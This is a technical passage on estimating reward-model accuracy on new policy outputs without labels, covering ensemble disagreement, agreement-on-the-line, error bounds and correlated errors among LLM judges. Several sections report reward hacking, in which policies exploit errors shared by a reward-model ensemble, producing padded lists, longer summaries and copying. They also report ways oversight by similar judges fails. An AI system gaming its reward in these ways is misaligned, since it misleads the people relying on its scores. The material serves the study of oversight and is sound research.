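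Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. A team needs new labels to know that the group is calibrated on new data, and once it has them it "might just as well use the labels directly". They also show that the disagreement rate is the error implied by the group's own probabilities. Counting disagreements is thus a form of average confidence that uses the share of models preferring a response instead of the logistic function of the gap.

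Kirsch and Gal tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, even on familiar data, and it was even worse on a set that mixed in images from another source. But the difference between error and disagreement leveled off, so the two still rose together almost linearly. Calibration doesn't explain that pattern, so there is some reason to use disagreement even where the theorem fails.

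Disagreement between models has been a poor direct estimate of error under distribution shift. Garg and colleagues found that it was off by 17 to 18 points on text. Li, Zhao and colleagues found an average error of 14.9 points on images, compared with 12.3 for average confidence and about 8.5 for ATC.

### Shared errors and noisy labels

Two classifiers that both misjudge a photograph may pick different wrong classes, and their disagreement then reveals a mistake. Two reward models that both misrank a pair always agree. For two equally accurate reward models,

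disagreement = 2 × (error rate − share of pairs both rank wrongly)

The disagreement rate therefore equals the error rate only if the models share exactly half of their errors. Two models that each have an error rate of 28% would disagree on 40% of pairs if their errors were independent and on none if their errors were identical.

Suppose the team in the running example trains a second reward model that is also right on 72% of the old pairs. The two models agree on 78% of the old pairs and 74% of the new ones, so the direct estimate of accuracy on the new pairs is 74%. The same method gives 78% on the old pairs, which is 6 points too high. Both models were wrong on 17% of the old pairs, which is 61% of each model's errors.

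On the new pairs, the two models disagree 26% of the time. If they are still equally accurate, each is wrong alone on 13% of pairs. If their accuracy is 78%, each is wrong on 22% of pairs, including 9% where both are wrong. If it is 58%, each is wrong on 42%, including 29% where both are wrong. If the fraction of each model's errors shared with the other stayed at 61%, accuracy would be 67%. The team can't measure that fraction on the new pairs because, without labels, it can't tell when both models are wrong.

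Label noise also breaks the equality between disagreement and measured error. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two responses. For the group of models to be calibrated against individual labels, 30% of training runs would have to produce a reward model that scores the second response higher. But a well-trained reward model scores the first response about 0.85 higher, and a new seed changes the ranking only if it pushes that gap below zero. If seeds move the gap much less than that, nearly every model ranks the first response higher. Disagreement between the models is then close to zero, even though a new label differs from each of their rankings 30% of the time.

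In Kirsch and Gal's terms, the theorem requires disagreement to reflect total uncertainty, which combines uncertainty about the model with ambiguity in the labels. If reward models have all learned the majority's preference, their disagreement does not reflect that ambiguity, so agreement can at best show how often a reward model picks the truly preferred response. If InstructGPT's label errors were evenly spread, two such models might agree on 83% of pairs while each matched only 72% of labels.

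The team wants to know true accuracy, but label noise makes the method harder to check. If agreement between models exceeds measured accuracy on the old pairs, the cause could be noisy labels, shared errors or both. Two models trained on the same mislabeled comparisons may also learn the same mistake.

### What a second reward model can detect

The simple model of quality and error from earlier sections shows which changes affect agreement. Both reward models start with 75% accuracy, and their errors have a correlation of 0.41, which makes their agreement 75% too. The policy trains against the first reward model. A reward model that overrates the padded style adds 3 to the score of a response in that style.

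| Change in the policy's responses | First model's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| Spread of quality halves | 65% | 68% |
| All responses equally good, or nearly so | 50% | 64% |
| Spreads of quality and error both halve | 75% | 75% |
| 29% of responses padded, only the first model overrates them | 67% | 67% |
| 29% of responses padded, both models overrate them | 67% | 82% |
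| One padded response in every pair, both models overrate it | 56% | 92% |

Agreement has two advantages over the size of the reward gap. It doesn't change when quality and error shrink together, a case in which ATC gave a false alarm. It also falls when the first model has a bias that the second lacks, while confidence-based estimates rise. This matters in policy training because the policy learns to exploit the errors of the reward model it trains against. If the team later adds the second model to the reward, the policy can learn to exploit that model too, and agreement between the two becomes weaker evidence of accuracy.

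When both models overrate the padded style, agreement is as misleading as confidence. It rises to 82% while accuracy falls to 67%.

### Agreement-on-the-line

On the old pairs, the team can compare agreement with accuracy and correct for the difference. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) extends that correction to new data. It builds on a 2021 result by Miller and colleagues, who plotted many models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data and found that on many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The fit was best after a probit transform, which replaces each percentage with the point on a standard normal curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 72% becomes about 0.58 and 84% becomes about 1.

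Drawing that line requires labels for the new data. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same one, and agreement needs no labels. For a reward model, their simpler method, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Train several reward models and measure each one's accuracy on the old pairs.
2. For every two models, measure how often they agree on the old pairs and on the new pairs.
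3. Apply the probit transform and fit a straight line that predicts new agreement from old agreement, with slope a and intercept b.
4. Apply that line to each model's old accuracy: estimated accuracy = Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b).

Suppose the fitted slope is 0.9 and the intercept is −0.05. The old accuracy of 72% becomes 0.583 on the probit scale, the line maps this to 0.475, and Φ(0.475) is about 68%. This estimate is 6 points below the direct one because it accounts for how much the models' agreement exceeded their accuracy on the old pairs.

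A second method, ALine-D, also uses how far each pair of models lies from the line. It estimates the average of two models' transformed accuracies on new data as

Φ⁻¹(new agreement) + a × (average transformed old accuracy − Φ⁻¹(old agreement))

The team's two reward models agree on 78% of old pairs and 74% of new ones. The models lie on the line, so this calculation also gives an estimated accuracy of 68%. If they had agreed on only 71% of the new pairs, the estimate would be 65%. ALine-D uses one such equation for each pair of models and finds the accuracies that best fit all the equations, which requires at least three models.

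On eight image datasets where the linear relationship held, ALine-D's average errors ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 points, compared with 2.6 to 9.0 for direct agreement. ATC did almost as well as ALine-D, with average errors of 0.7 to 4.4 points, and was slightly more accurate on two of the datasets. ALine-D's advantage over ATC was clearest for the models a team most needs to identify, those with low accuracy on the new data, because ATC was unreliable for them.

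The method can also work with checkpoints from a single training run. Baek and colleagues applied ALine-D to checkpoints saved while training one classifier, and its average error was 2.2 points on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on a newly collected version of ImageNet. A team could do the same with its reward model if the checkpoints' accuracies vary enough to determine a slope. With three reward models that all score between 71% and 73%, sampling noise would largely determine the fitted line.

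### Why the reward models need different heads

Baek and colleagues mostly studied networks trained from scratch for many passes through the data. Developers usually build a reward model by giving a pretrained language model a new output layer, called a head, that produces a single score, and then training the model briefly. Reward models built on the same base may stay so similar that they make the same errors on new text.

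*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this with pretrained image and language models. Between training runs, the researchers varied only the random starting weights of the head, the order of the training data, or which 10% of the data each model saw. The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, so a 10% error on a true score of 60% means an estimate of 54% or 66%.

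| What differed between runs | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Data order | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Data subsets | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Only random heads reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two sources of variation, models agreed almost as often on new data as on old, so the agreement line was close to the diagonal. In the running example, a line on the diagonal would predict the old accuracy of 72% regardless of the true accuracy on the new data.

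The ranking had exceptions. When the researchers trained only a head on GPT-2 Medium for sentence inference, data subsets gave a lower error (5.3%) than random heads (5.9%). All three sources of variation worked when models wrote out answers to questions instead of marking them in a passage. Those models had no new head, so the researchers randomized the small sets of added weights used in fine-tuning. They attribute the result to the huge number of possible answers, so it may not carry over to judges that write a verdict on two responses, where there are only two options.

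The study doesn't explain why random heads work so well. For a linear head on a frozen base model, one plausible reason is that training changes the head's weights only along directions that occur in the training examples. In other directions each head keeps its random starting weights, so the heads give different scores to features that appear only in new data. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights toward zero, would gradually remove this randomness.

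A team that wants to use agreement-on-the-line should therefore train several reward models with different random heads rather than rely on reshuffled data. It can also mix base models. With fine-tuned models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, ALine-D's error on questions about Amazon reviews was 3.6%, compared with 24.4% for ATC and 26.5% for direct agreement. The same study found only a weak linear relationship among checkpoints of a language model used without fine-tuning, so a team shouldn't count on a reliable line from judges it only prompts.

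None of these experiments used preference pairs. The sentence-inference task is perhaps the closest, since it involves judging two texts. With several base models in the group, ALine-D's error on this task was 2.9%, slightly higher than direct agreement's 2.5%.

### Shifts where the line fails

In Baek and colleagues' experiments, the linear relationship did not hold on Camelyon17, the tumor dataset on which ATC also did badly. Old accuracy explained only 26% of the variation in new accuracy, and old agreement explained 23% of the variation in new agreement. But ALine-D's average error was 5.5 points, less than half of ATC's 11.9. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, old accuracy and old agreement explained 74% and 42% of the variation in their new counterparts, and average confidence estimated accuracy slightly better than ALine-D.

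Agreement lost its linear pattern along with accuracy, so a team can check the linear fit for agreement before trusting an estimate. The check has to be strict. For ImageNet photographs with a glass-blur effect, *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* reports an R² of 0.87 for agreement, but ALine-D's error was 74% of the true accuracy, compared with 16% for ATC. The researchers excluded shifts with an R² of 0.95 or less from their main comparison, and ATC was generally much better on those shifts.

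A good fit doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. The earlier worlds A and B differ only in whether people like the padded style, so all the agreement rates are the same in both. The team would fit the same line and report the same accuracy, although the true accuracies are 78% and 58%.

The method thus relies on the observation that accuracy follows a line whenever agreement does. The evidence for this comes mostly from new photographs, corrupted images and texts from new sources. Nobody optimized these to score well with the classifier under test, whereas policy training does optimize responses to score well with the reward model. Baek and colleagues also cite work that found curved or even negative relationships between accuracy on old and new data. If the relationship were negative for a policy's responses, the reward models that did best on the old pairs would do worst on the new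 ones.

### Training models to find the errors

Instead of waiting for models to disagree by chance, a team can train them to disagree where the reward model is probably wrong. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, do this in rounds. For preference pairs, the procedure would be:

1. Train a group of models on the old labels.
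2. Flag each new pair on which the group's majority vote differs from the reward model's choice.
3. Give each flagged pair the label opposite to the reward model's choice, and train a new version of the group on the old labels plus these guessed ones, which get a small weight.
4. Repeat this about five times, then report the share of new pairs without a flag as the accuracy.

Chen, Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the true accuracy under three conditions. The group must mostly be right where the original model is right, and it must keep disagreeing with that model on flagged examples. On that model's remaining errors, the group's members must either be right or disagree with one another.

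They tested two versions on 59 combinations of training and test data. On the sentiment of Amazon reviews, accuracy estimates from a group of models with different random starting weights had an average error of 6.5 points. A version that also trained the models to represent old and new reviews similarly had an error of 1.8 points, compared with 29.0 for estimates based on average confidence. On wildlife photographs, the random-weights version did better, with an error of 1.5 points against 3.5, because the mix of species differed between the two sets of images, which made matching them misleading.

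The method was much worse at finding which reviews the classifier got wrong. On the Amazon reviews, the version with the 1.8-point error had an F1 score of 0.43. F1 combines the share of flags that are real errors with the share of errors that are flagged. These shares are about equal if the number of flags is about right, so more than half of the flags were on reviews the classifier had judged correctly. The accuracy estimate was good because there were about as many false flags as missed errors.

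Near ties would produce similar offsetting mistakes in a reward model. If the reward model's choices and the group's majority votes on these pairs are random and independent, they differ on about half of them. The group then flags about as many pairs as the reward model ranks wrongly, but its flags don't show which ones those are. If the models share the random influences that decide near ties, the group flags too few. It also flags too few if the whole group overrates the padded style, because training on guessed labels can only start from pairs where the models already disagree.

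Monitoring a training run with this method takes a lot of compute. With five models and five rounds, the team would fine-tune 25 times for each policy checkpoint.

### A bound based on the worst plausible critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that earlier estimators usually overestimate accuracy, and by more as the true accuracy falls. Their own method aims to put an upper limit on a classifier's error on new data. It trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first as much as possible on old data and disagree as much as possible on new data. The disagreement discrepancy, Δ, is the critic's disagreement rate on new data minus its rate on old data.

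If the critic's rankings were the truth, the reward model's error rate would have risen by exactly Δ. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that true labels imply a rise no larger than the one their critic finds. With probability at least 1 − δ, it then follows that

new error ≤ old error + Δ + √((n_old + 4n_new) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_old × n_new))

where n_old and n_new are the numbers of examples. With 1,000 pairs of each kind and δ = 0.05, the last term is 8.7 percentage points.

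This method allows for world B. A critic that penalizes padding can agree with the reward model on every old pair and contradict it on the 200 new pairs that compare a padded response with a plain one. If that is the best critic, Δ is 20 points and the bound on the error is 28 + 20 + 8.7, or about 57%. Accuracy is therefore at least 43%, which is true in both worlds. However, the team gets the same bound in world A, where accuracy is 78%, and might stop a good run. With 10,000 pairs of each kind, the lower bound on accuracy would rise only to 49%.

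The bound was almost always valid in Rosenfeld and Garg's tests on image classifiers, and it remained informative for accuracy drops as large as 70 points. Their critics were linear functions of either the classifier's internal features or its final outputs. Only internal features would work for a reward model. Its final output for a pair is in effect the reward gap, and a linear critic that takes only the gap as input and treats the two responses symmetrically must agree with the reward model on every pair or on none.

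A linear critic can penalize padding only if the reward model's internal features represent padding in a simple way. If the policy learns a subtly false style of argument that those features don't capture, the critic may fail to detect it, and the bound could be wrong. The assumption is therefore less secure for preferences than the image results suggest.

The bound also depends on training the critic well. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that an unsuitable training objective can underestimate the discrepancy, which makes the bound look tighter when it is invalid. Preference pairs make this problem easier, because contradicting the reward model means choosing the other response. The team can train the critic as a two-class classifier, using the reward model's choices as labels on old pairs and the opposite choices on new ones. Training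 could still miss the critic with the largest discrepancy, so a low discrepancy is weaker evidence than a high one.

### An outside model as the reference

Models trained on the same labels and built on the same base can easily learn the same mistakes. A team could instead compare its reward model with a large model built elsewhere. The outside model then acts as a noisy labeler, and if its errors are independent of the reward model's, the earlier formula for noisy labels gives the rate at which the two models agree.

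Suppose the reward model and the outside model agree on 62% of the new pairs. If the outside model is right 80% of the time, the reward model's accuracy is 70%. If the outside model is right only 70% of the time, the reward model's accuracy is 80%. The team therefore needs to know the outside model's accuracy on the new pairs, so it still has to estimate a model's accuracy without labels. Both figures also assume that the two models' errors are independent, and shared errors would make them too high.

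FRAP, the method of Li, Zhao and colleagues, combines the two models' probabilities instead of treating the outside model as simply right or wrong. It rescales the outside model's probabilities to resemble those of the original classifier, then averages the two, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident on each example. It measures how well the original classifier's probabilities match this average and applies its threshold to that score.

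This worked better than treating the outside model's answers as correct labels, which gave an average error of 10.3 points compared with FRAP's 6.5. The outside model was CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions. Replacing CLIP with random probabilities, as a control, gave an error of 8.1, slightly better than ATC. Most of FRAP's accuracy therefore seems to come from the original classifier's confidence and the threshold, though CLIP makes a modest, useful contribution.

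FRAP's reliance on confidence is a weakness for reward models. Suppose the reward model prefers a padded response with 95% confidence, and the outside model prefers the plain one with 70%. The weighted average gives the padded response a 67% chance of being better, and FRAP scores the pair 0.66. When both models prefer the same response with 60% confidence, the score is only 0.52. FRAP would therefore count the disputed ranking as correct before the one the models agree on. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested the method only on images and left language to future work. A team that adapts it should also look separately at pairs where the reward model is confident and the outside model disagrees, because averaging can hide these disagreements.

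## Errors that all reward models share

When two reward models overrate the same style, their agreement can rise while their accuracy falls. Each model's error has a part that both models share and a part specific to that model, and disagreement between them can reveal only the specific part.

### Common and individual error

Take a panel of J reward models that score responses on the same scale. For a response of true quality q, model j gives the score

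r_j = q + c + u_j

Here c is the common error, which shifts every model's score for that response by the same amount, and u_j is the individual error of model j. Over the policy's responses to a prompt, both errors average zero, and the individual errors are unrelated to c and to each other. If σ² is the variance of one model's total error and ρ is the correlation between two models' total errors, then the common error has variance ρσ² and each individual error has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

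Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this split to compare the error that survives averaging with the error that a team can observe:

1. Averaging the J scores leaves c unchanged and divides the variance of the individual errors by J. The average error therefore has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J).
2. Subtracting the panel's average score from each model's score removes both q and c, so only individual error remains. Its expected mean square, which measures disagreement, is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.
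3. The two quantities add up to σ². Any error variance that doesn't appear as disagreement is still in the average.

If four reward models have errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.6, disagreement between them accounts for 0.4 × 3/4 = 30% of the error variance. The other 70% remains in their average score, and most of it is error that all four share. If the errors were independent, only 25% would remain.

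The effective number of models is the number of independent models whose average would be equally reliable:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The effective number of models in this panel is 4/2.8, or about 1.4. Adding similar models hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.7 here. In the simple model from earlier sections, where quality and a reward model's error both have variance 1, one reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly and the average of these four ranks 78% correctly. Averaging a hundred such models would raise this to 79%, while averaging four independent ones would raise it to 85%.

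The table starts from the panel of four and changes the policy's responses in three ways.

| Change in the policy's responses | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the four-model average | Agreement between two models | Disagreement in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 78% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Variance of individual error rises by 1 | 70% | 75% | 68% | 1.05 |
| Variance of common error rises by 1 | 70% | 71% | 83% | 0.30 |
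| Common error replaces half the variance in quality | 67% | 68% | 80% | 0.30 |

Individual and common error lower a single reward model's accuracy by the same amount, but individual error reduces agreement to 68%, while common error raises it to 83%. In the last row, accuracy drops by 8 points and neither measure of agreement changes.

A team should measure disagreement between reward models on reward gaps rather than raw scores. If one model adds a constant to all its scores for a prompt, that constant would count as disagreement in the raw scores, but it cancels out in the gaps between them.

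### Why scores can't identify the common error

The last row of the table is an instance of a general result that Afrin and Shihab prove in a few lines. Take any function h that assigns a number to each response and averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Now suppose that the true quality is q + h instead of q, and the common error is c − h instead of c. Model j's score is then

(q + h) + (c − h) + u_j = q + c + u_j

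This is the same score as before, so every agreement rate and measure of disagreement is the same too, but the error in the panel's average has changed by h. Since h could be anything, no calculation on the scores alone can recover the common error.

Two choices of h show how wide the uncertainty is. If h equals c, the common error disappears, everything the models agree about is real quality, and the accuracy of one model in the panel of four would be 85%. If h cancels the variation in quality, all the responses are equally good, everything the models agree about is error, and that accuracy would be 50%. It could be even lower if people dislike what the models have learned to reward, such as the padded style in world B.

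Garg and colleagues' limit on unlabeled data implies that some assumption is necessary. Afrin and Shihab prove that adding more reward models doesn't remove that need. A thousand reward models would measure the sum of quality and shared error very precisely, but they wouldn't show how much of that sum is error.

### What outside information would add

To separate true quality, q, from the error that the panel's models share, a team needs an anchor, which is a measure of quality from outside the panel. Few anchors are perfect. Suppose the anchor equals q plus independent noise of variance τ², and the team subtracts it from the panel's average score. The variance of the remainder is the variance of the panel's average error plus τ². The team can't distinguish the anchor's noise from shared error, so if it treats an imperfect anchor as the truth, it will overestimate the shared error. If the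 anchor makes the same mistakes as the panel, the subtraction cancels them, and the team will underestimate the shared error.

Using two anchors can remove the anchor noise from the estimate. Afrin and Shihab subtract each anchor from the panel's average, multiply the two differences for each response, and average the products. The anchors' errors cancel out if they are unrelated to each other and to the panel's errors. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625 and the anchor noise had variance 1, one anchor gave an estimate of 1.626 and two gave 0.623. They think the method is most credible when the anchors work differently, such as an answer key and a held-out judge. Two related language models would be a poor choice.

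The alternative is to assume more about how the scores arise. CARE, a method for combining judges' scores that Afrin and Shihab discuss, assumes that all the scores come from a response's hidden quality and certain hidden biases. If that assumption is right, CARE can recover quality without labels, but the team would have to justify the assumption for its own policy's responses.

### Early experiments with reward model ensembles

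Experiments from 2022 and 2023 tested whether disagreement among reward models used together as an ensemble shows where the models are wrong. The experiments used reward models with at most a few billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned every member of an ensemble from the same pretrained language model. The members differed in the random weights of their final layer and in which of Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons they trained on. To test the members' disagreement, the researchers used the predictions of an "oracle", a model trained on all the human labels, as the right probabilities for the comparisons. They trained the ensemble on a smaller set of labels sampled from those predictions.

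The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance on a comparison and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. In a separate test on human labels, using the ensemble's disagreement to choose which comparisons to label was no better than choosing at random. The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, so the weakness was specific to disagreement. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they came from one pretrained model.

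In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) got better results from ensembles that were no more varied. Their five reward models shared a pretrained model and training data, and differed only in random seed. The labels came from a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of them to imitate human disagreement. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

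With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score over single models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum score across the ensemble or penalizing variance between its members prevented overoptimization, but taking the plain average did not when labels were noisy. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably limited how much the policy improved.

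These results are compatible. Gleave and Irving measured whether disagreement predicts error on ordinary comparisons, mostly between responses that no policy had optimized. Disagreement is probably more informative on responses that a policy has learned to produce because one particular reward model scores them too high. Coste and colleagues' setup may also have favored ensembles, because randomly flipped labels contain no consistent false pattern for all five models to learn.

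Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) provide more recent support in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They trained ten reward models identically on the same data and found that the scores for a single response varied widely. They then trained 80 GPT-2 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with a drift penalty that grows with the ensemble's variance. A larger reward model scored 29% of the ordinary policies below the starting policy, compared with 5% of the penalized ones. Average quality was about the same in both groups. However, their theory assumes that each score is the true reward plus independent, zero-mean noise, so it excludes errors that all the reward models share.

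### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. This let them compare "pretrain ensembles", whose five members come from different pretraining runs, with "finetune ensembles", whose members share one pretraining run.

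The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged once a policy started optimizing for reward. Given 16 candidate responses, two models from different pretraining runs gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time. During reinforcement learning on summaries, the researchers sampled five responses per prompt every 2,000 steps and found that the rank correlation between reward models fell as training went on. It fell furthest when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for models from different pretraining runs than for models from the same run.

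Separate pretraining also produced better policies. In best-of-n sampling on summaries, responses chosen by single reward models beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 90% for a pretrain ensemble.

Even so, the researchers found five habits that policies acquired whether they trained on a pretrain ensemble or on any one of its members:

- Helpful answers turned into lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them, but the share rose to roughly 50% after training on the ensemble.
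- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied much more from the original post. The longest sequence of characters they had in common with it also doubled.
- News summaries that the policy learned to write for factual accuracy became very short.
- Those news summaries also dropped most of their specifics, such as numbers.

Length bias shows how a small, real preference can become an error that reward models share. In the human comparisons, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones. All the reward models learned this preference and extended it to lengths far beyond any in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's uncertainty tends to be high near the boundary between good and bad examples but too low far from the training data. A policy can move its responses into a region where every member extrapolates the same way and makes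 the same error with high confidence.

Shared errors affected the evaluation too. The researchers' main judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When they repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, which wasn't trained on that data, they found more reward hacking. A team could miss a decline for the same reason if its outside judge was trained on the same comparisons as its reward models.

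Disagreement among the members rose in these experiments even though they all rewarded some of the same flaws in the responses. A team tracking disagreement would have been warned that the responses had become unlike the training data, but it couldn't have judged from the size of the rise how bad the shared errors were.

### Correlated errors in newer language models

Many teams now use large language models as judges, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers on another 12,032. When two models in the smaller group were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger group the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

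This measure can't be applied to preference pairs, because two models that both get a pair wrong always agree. But the researchers also used one model's answers to grade other models, and this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because shared mistakes counted as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models' agreement exceeds what their accuracies alone would produce. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

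The same paper shows that judges favor models that resemble them. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, similarity was still linked to favorable ratings after controlling for accuracy.

Shared mistakes can become rarer even as error correlation rises, because better models make fewer mistakes. Two models with 70% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.3 are both wrong on 15% of pairs, while two with 90% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5 are both wrong on 5.5%. But a method that counts disagreements can't detect a larger fraction of the errors that remain.

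*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine leading language models from seven developers. On 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.44, so the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 92.7% of pairs, less than the best single judge's 95.5%. Independent judges with the same accuracies would have reached about 99.5%.

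The result was similar on a task where the models judge how one sentence relates to another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The effective number was 2.18, and asking the models to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94. Some of the correlation arises because every judge is more likely to fail on a hard question. Even on the easiest questions, where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was only 2.67. Kohli's estimates for panels of people ranged from 4.0 to 5.8.

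Disagreement among the nine judges still helped identify likely mistakes. On the sentence task, the panel's answer was right 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed, but only 63.1% of the time when at least one dissented from the majority. By these figures, about 90% of the panel's mistakes occurred on questions with some dissent. However, unanimity was much weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges, who would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time when they all agreed, instead of 9.1%. These texts also did not come from a policy optimized against the judges.

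### Averaging under search

Afrin and Shihab also derive a limit on how much best-of-n sampling can inflate a panel's scores. If the panel's average error has variance v and extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution, the winning response's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln n) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. With n = 32 and a standard deviation of σ = 1 for each model's error, the limit is 2.6 for one reward model, 2.2 for the panel of four with a correlation of 0.6, and 1.3 for four independent models.

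The limit also applies to a search that adapts to earlier scores, as long as the errors satisfy the same assumptions at every step. Policy training can violate this condition by shifting the policy toward responses on which the reward models make larger errors.

To measure the effect of averaging, Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 panels that can be formed from five reward models. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each grade-school math problem, and an answer key was used to determine their true quality. On 120 test problems, averaging all five models lowered the overstatement by 0.107 on the audit's calibrated scale (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139) compared with using one model. The share of problems where the chosen answer was correct rose by 2.8 percentage points (0.3 to 5.8).

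So averaging lowered the scores more than it improved the choices. The full panel picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. None of the five other rules for using the models, including CARE, the minimum and the best single model, chose clearly better answers than the plain average. The test was hard because the language model solved only 3% of problems per attempt, which left few correct answers to find.

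An earlier audit in the same paper used a held-out reward model to measure quality. Panels of four models from three families had an effective number of about 1.5, close to the worked example's 1.4. Noise in the held-out model counts as common error, so the true number could be higher. Mistakes it shares with the panel would bias the figure upward.

Two held-out reward models from different families served as anchors, and each ranked eight responses per prompt from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On mathematics, the correlation between their rankings was 0.42. When at least one answer to a problem was correct, the two anchors put a correct one first 73% and 66% of the time, so both were informative about quality. On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21. At least one anchor must be a poor guide there, and we can't tell which without an answer key. This is discouraging for a team that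 needs label-free estimates, because open-ended prompts are the most likely to lack an answer key.

Even with good anchors, guaranteeing a limit on the panel's error takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived such a limit from two anchors and computed it for the math problems using 80 pairs of answers. It was too loose to be useful in any of the 855 settings they tried, and they estimate that a precise limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

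### How much variety helps

Members of a panel can differ in their random seed, pretraining run, model family or preference labels. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from panels whose members were pretrained separately than from panels whose members were only fine-tuned separately. The pretraining runs differed in more than the seed, because they used different samples of text from the same collection.

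Kim and colleagues estimated that, in their larger group of models, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. A shared architecture added about 8 points. Using models that differ in both company and architecture is worthwhile, but they would still agree on wrong answers far more often than the 13% expected by chance.

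Kohli found even smaller effects. On the sentence task, the average error correlation was only 0.047 higher for models from the same developer than for models from different ones. On preference pairs, the difference was 0.109. The three most correlated pairs on the sentence task all combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard questions.

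A team should therefore choose panel members by how weakly their errors correlate on labeled pairs, rather than by who developed them. If it can find suitable models, the gains could be large. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the effective number of independent judges in a panel of nine from 2.2 to 3.5. But models that err differently on the starting policy's responses may still extrapolate in the same way to those of a later policy, as the T5 reward models did with length.

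### Reading a change in agreement

The running example's two reward models are each right on 72% of the old pairs. They agree on 78% of the pairs, but would agree on about 60% if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues' measure divides this excess agreement by the largest excess possible, which gives (0.78 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.45. For two equally accurate models choosing between two responses, this is also the correlation between their errors.

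The two models agree on 74% of the new pairs. If they are still equally accurate and their accuracy is 78%, the correlation between their errors has fallen to 0.24. If their accuracy is 58%, the correlation is 0.47, almost the same as before. The higher accuracy therefore requires the errors to have become much less correlated, while the lower one requires almost no change. This is some reason to worry that accuracy is low, though policy training could change the correlation in either direction.

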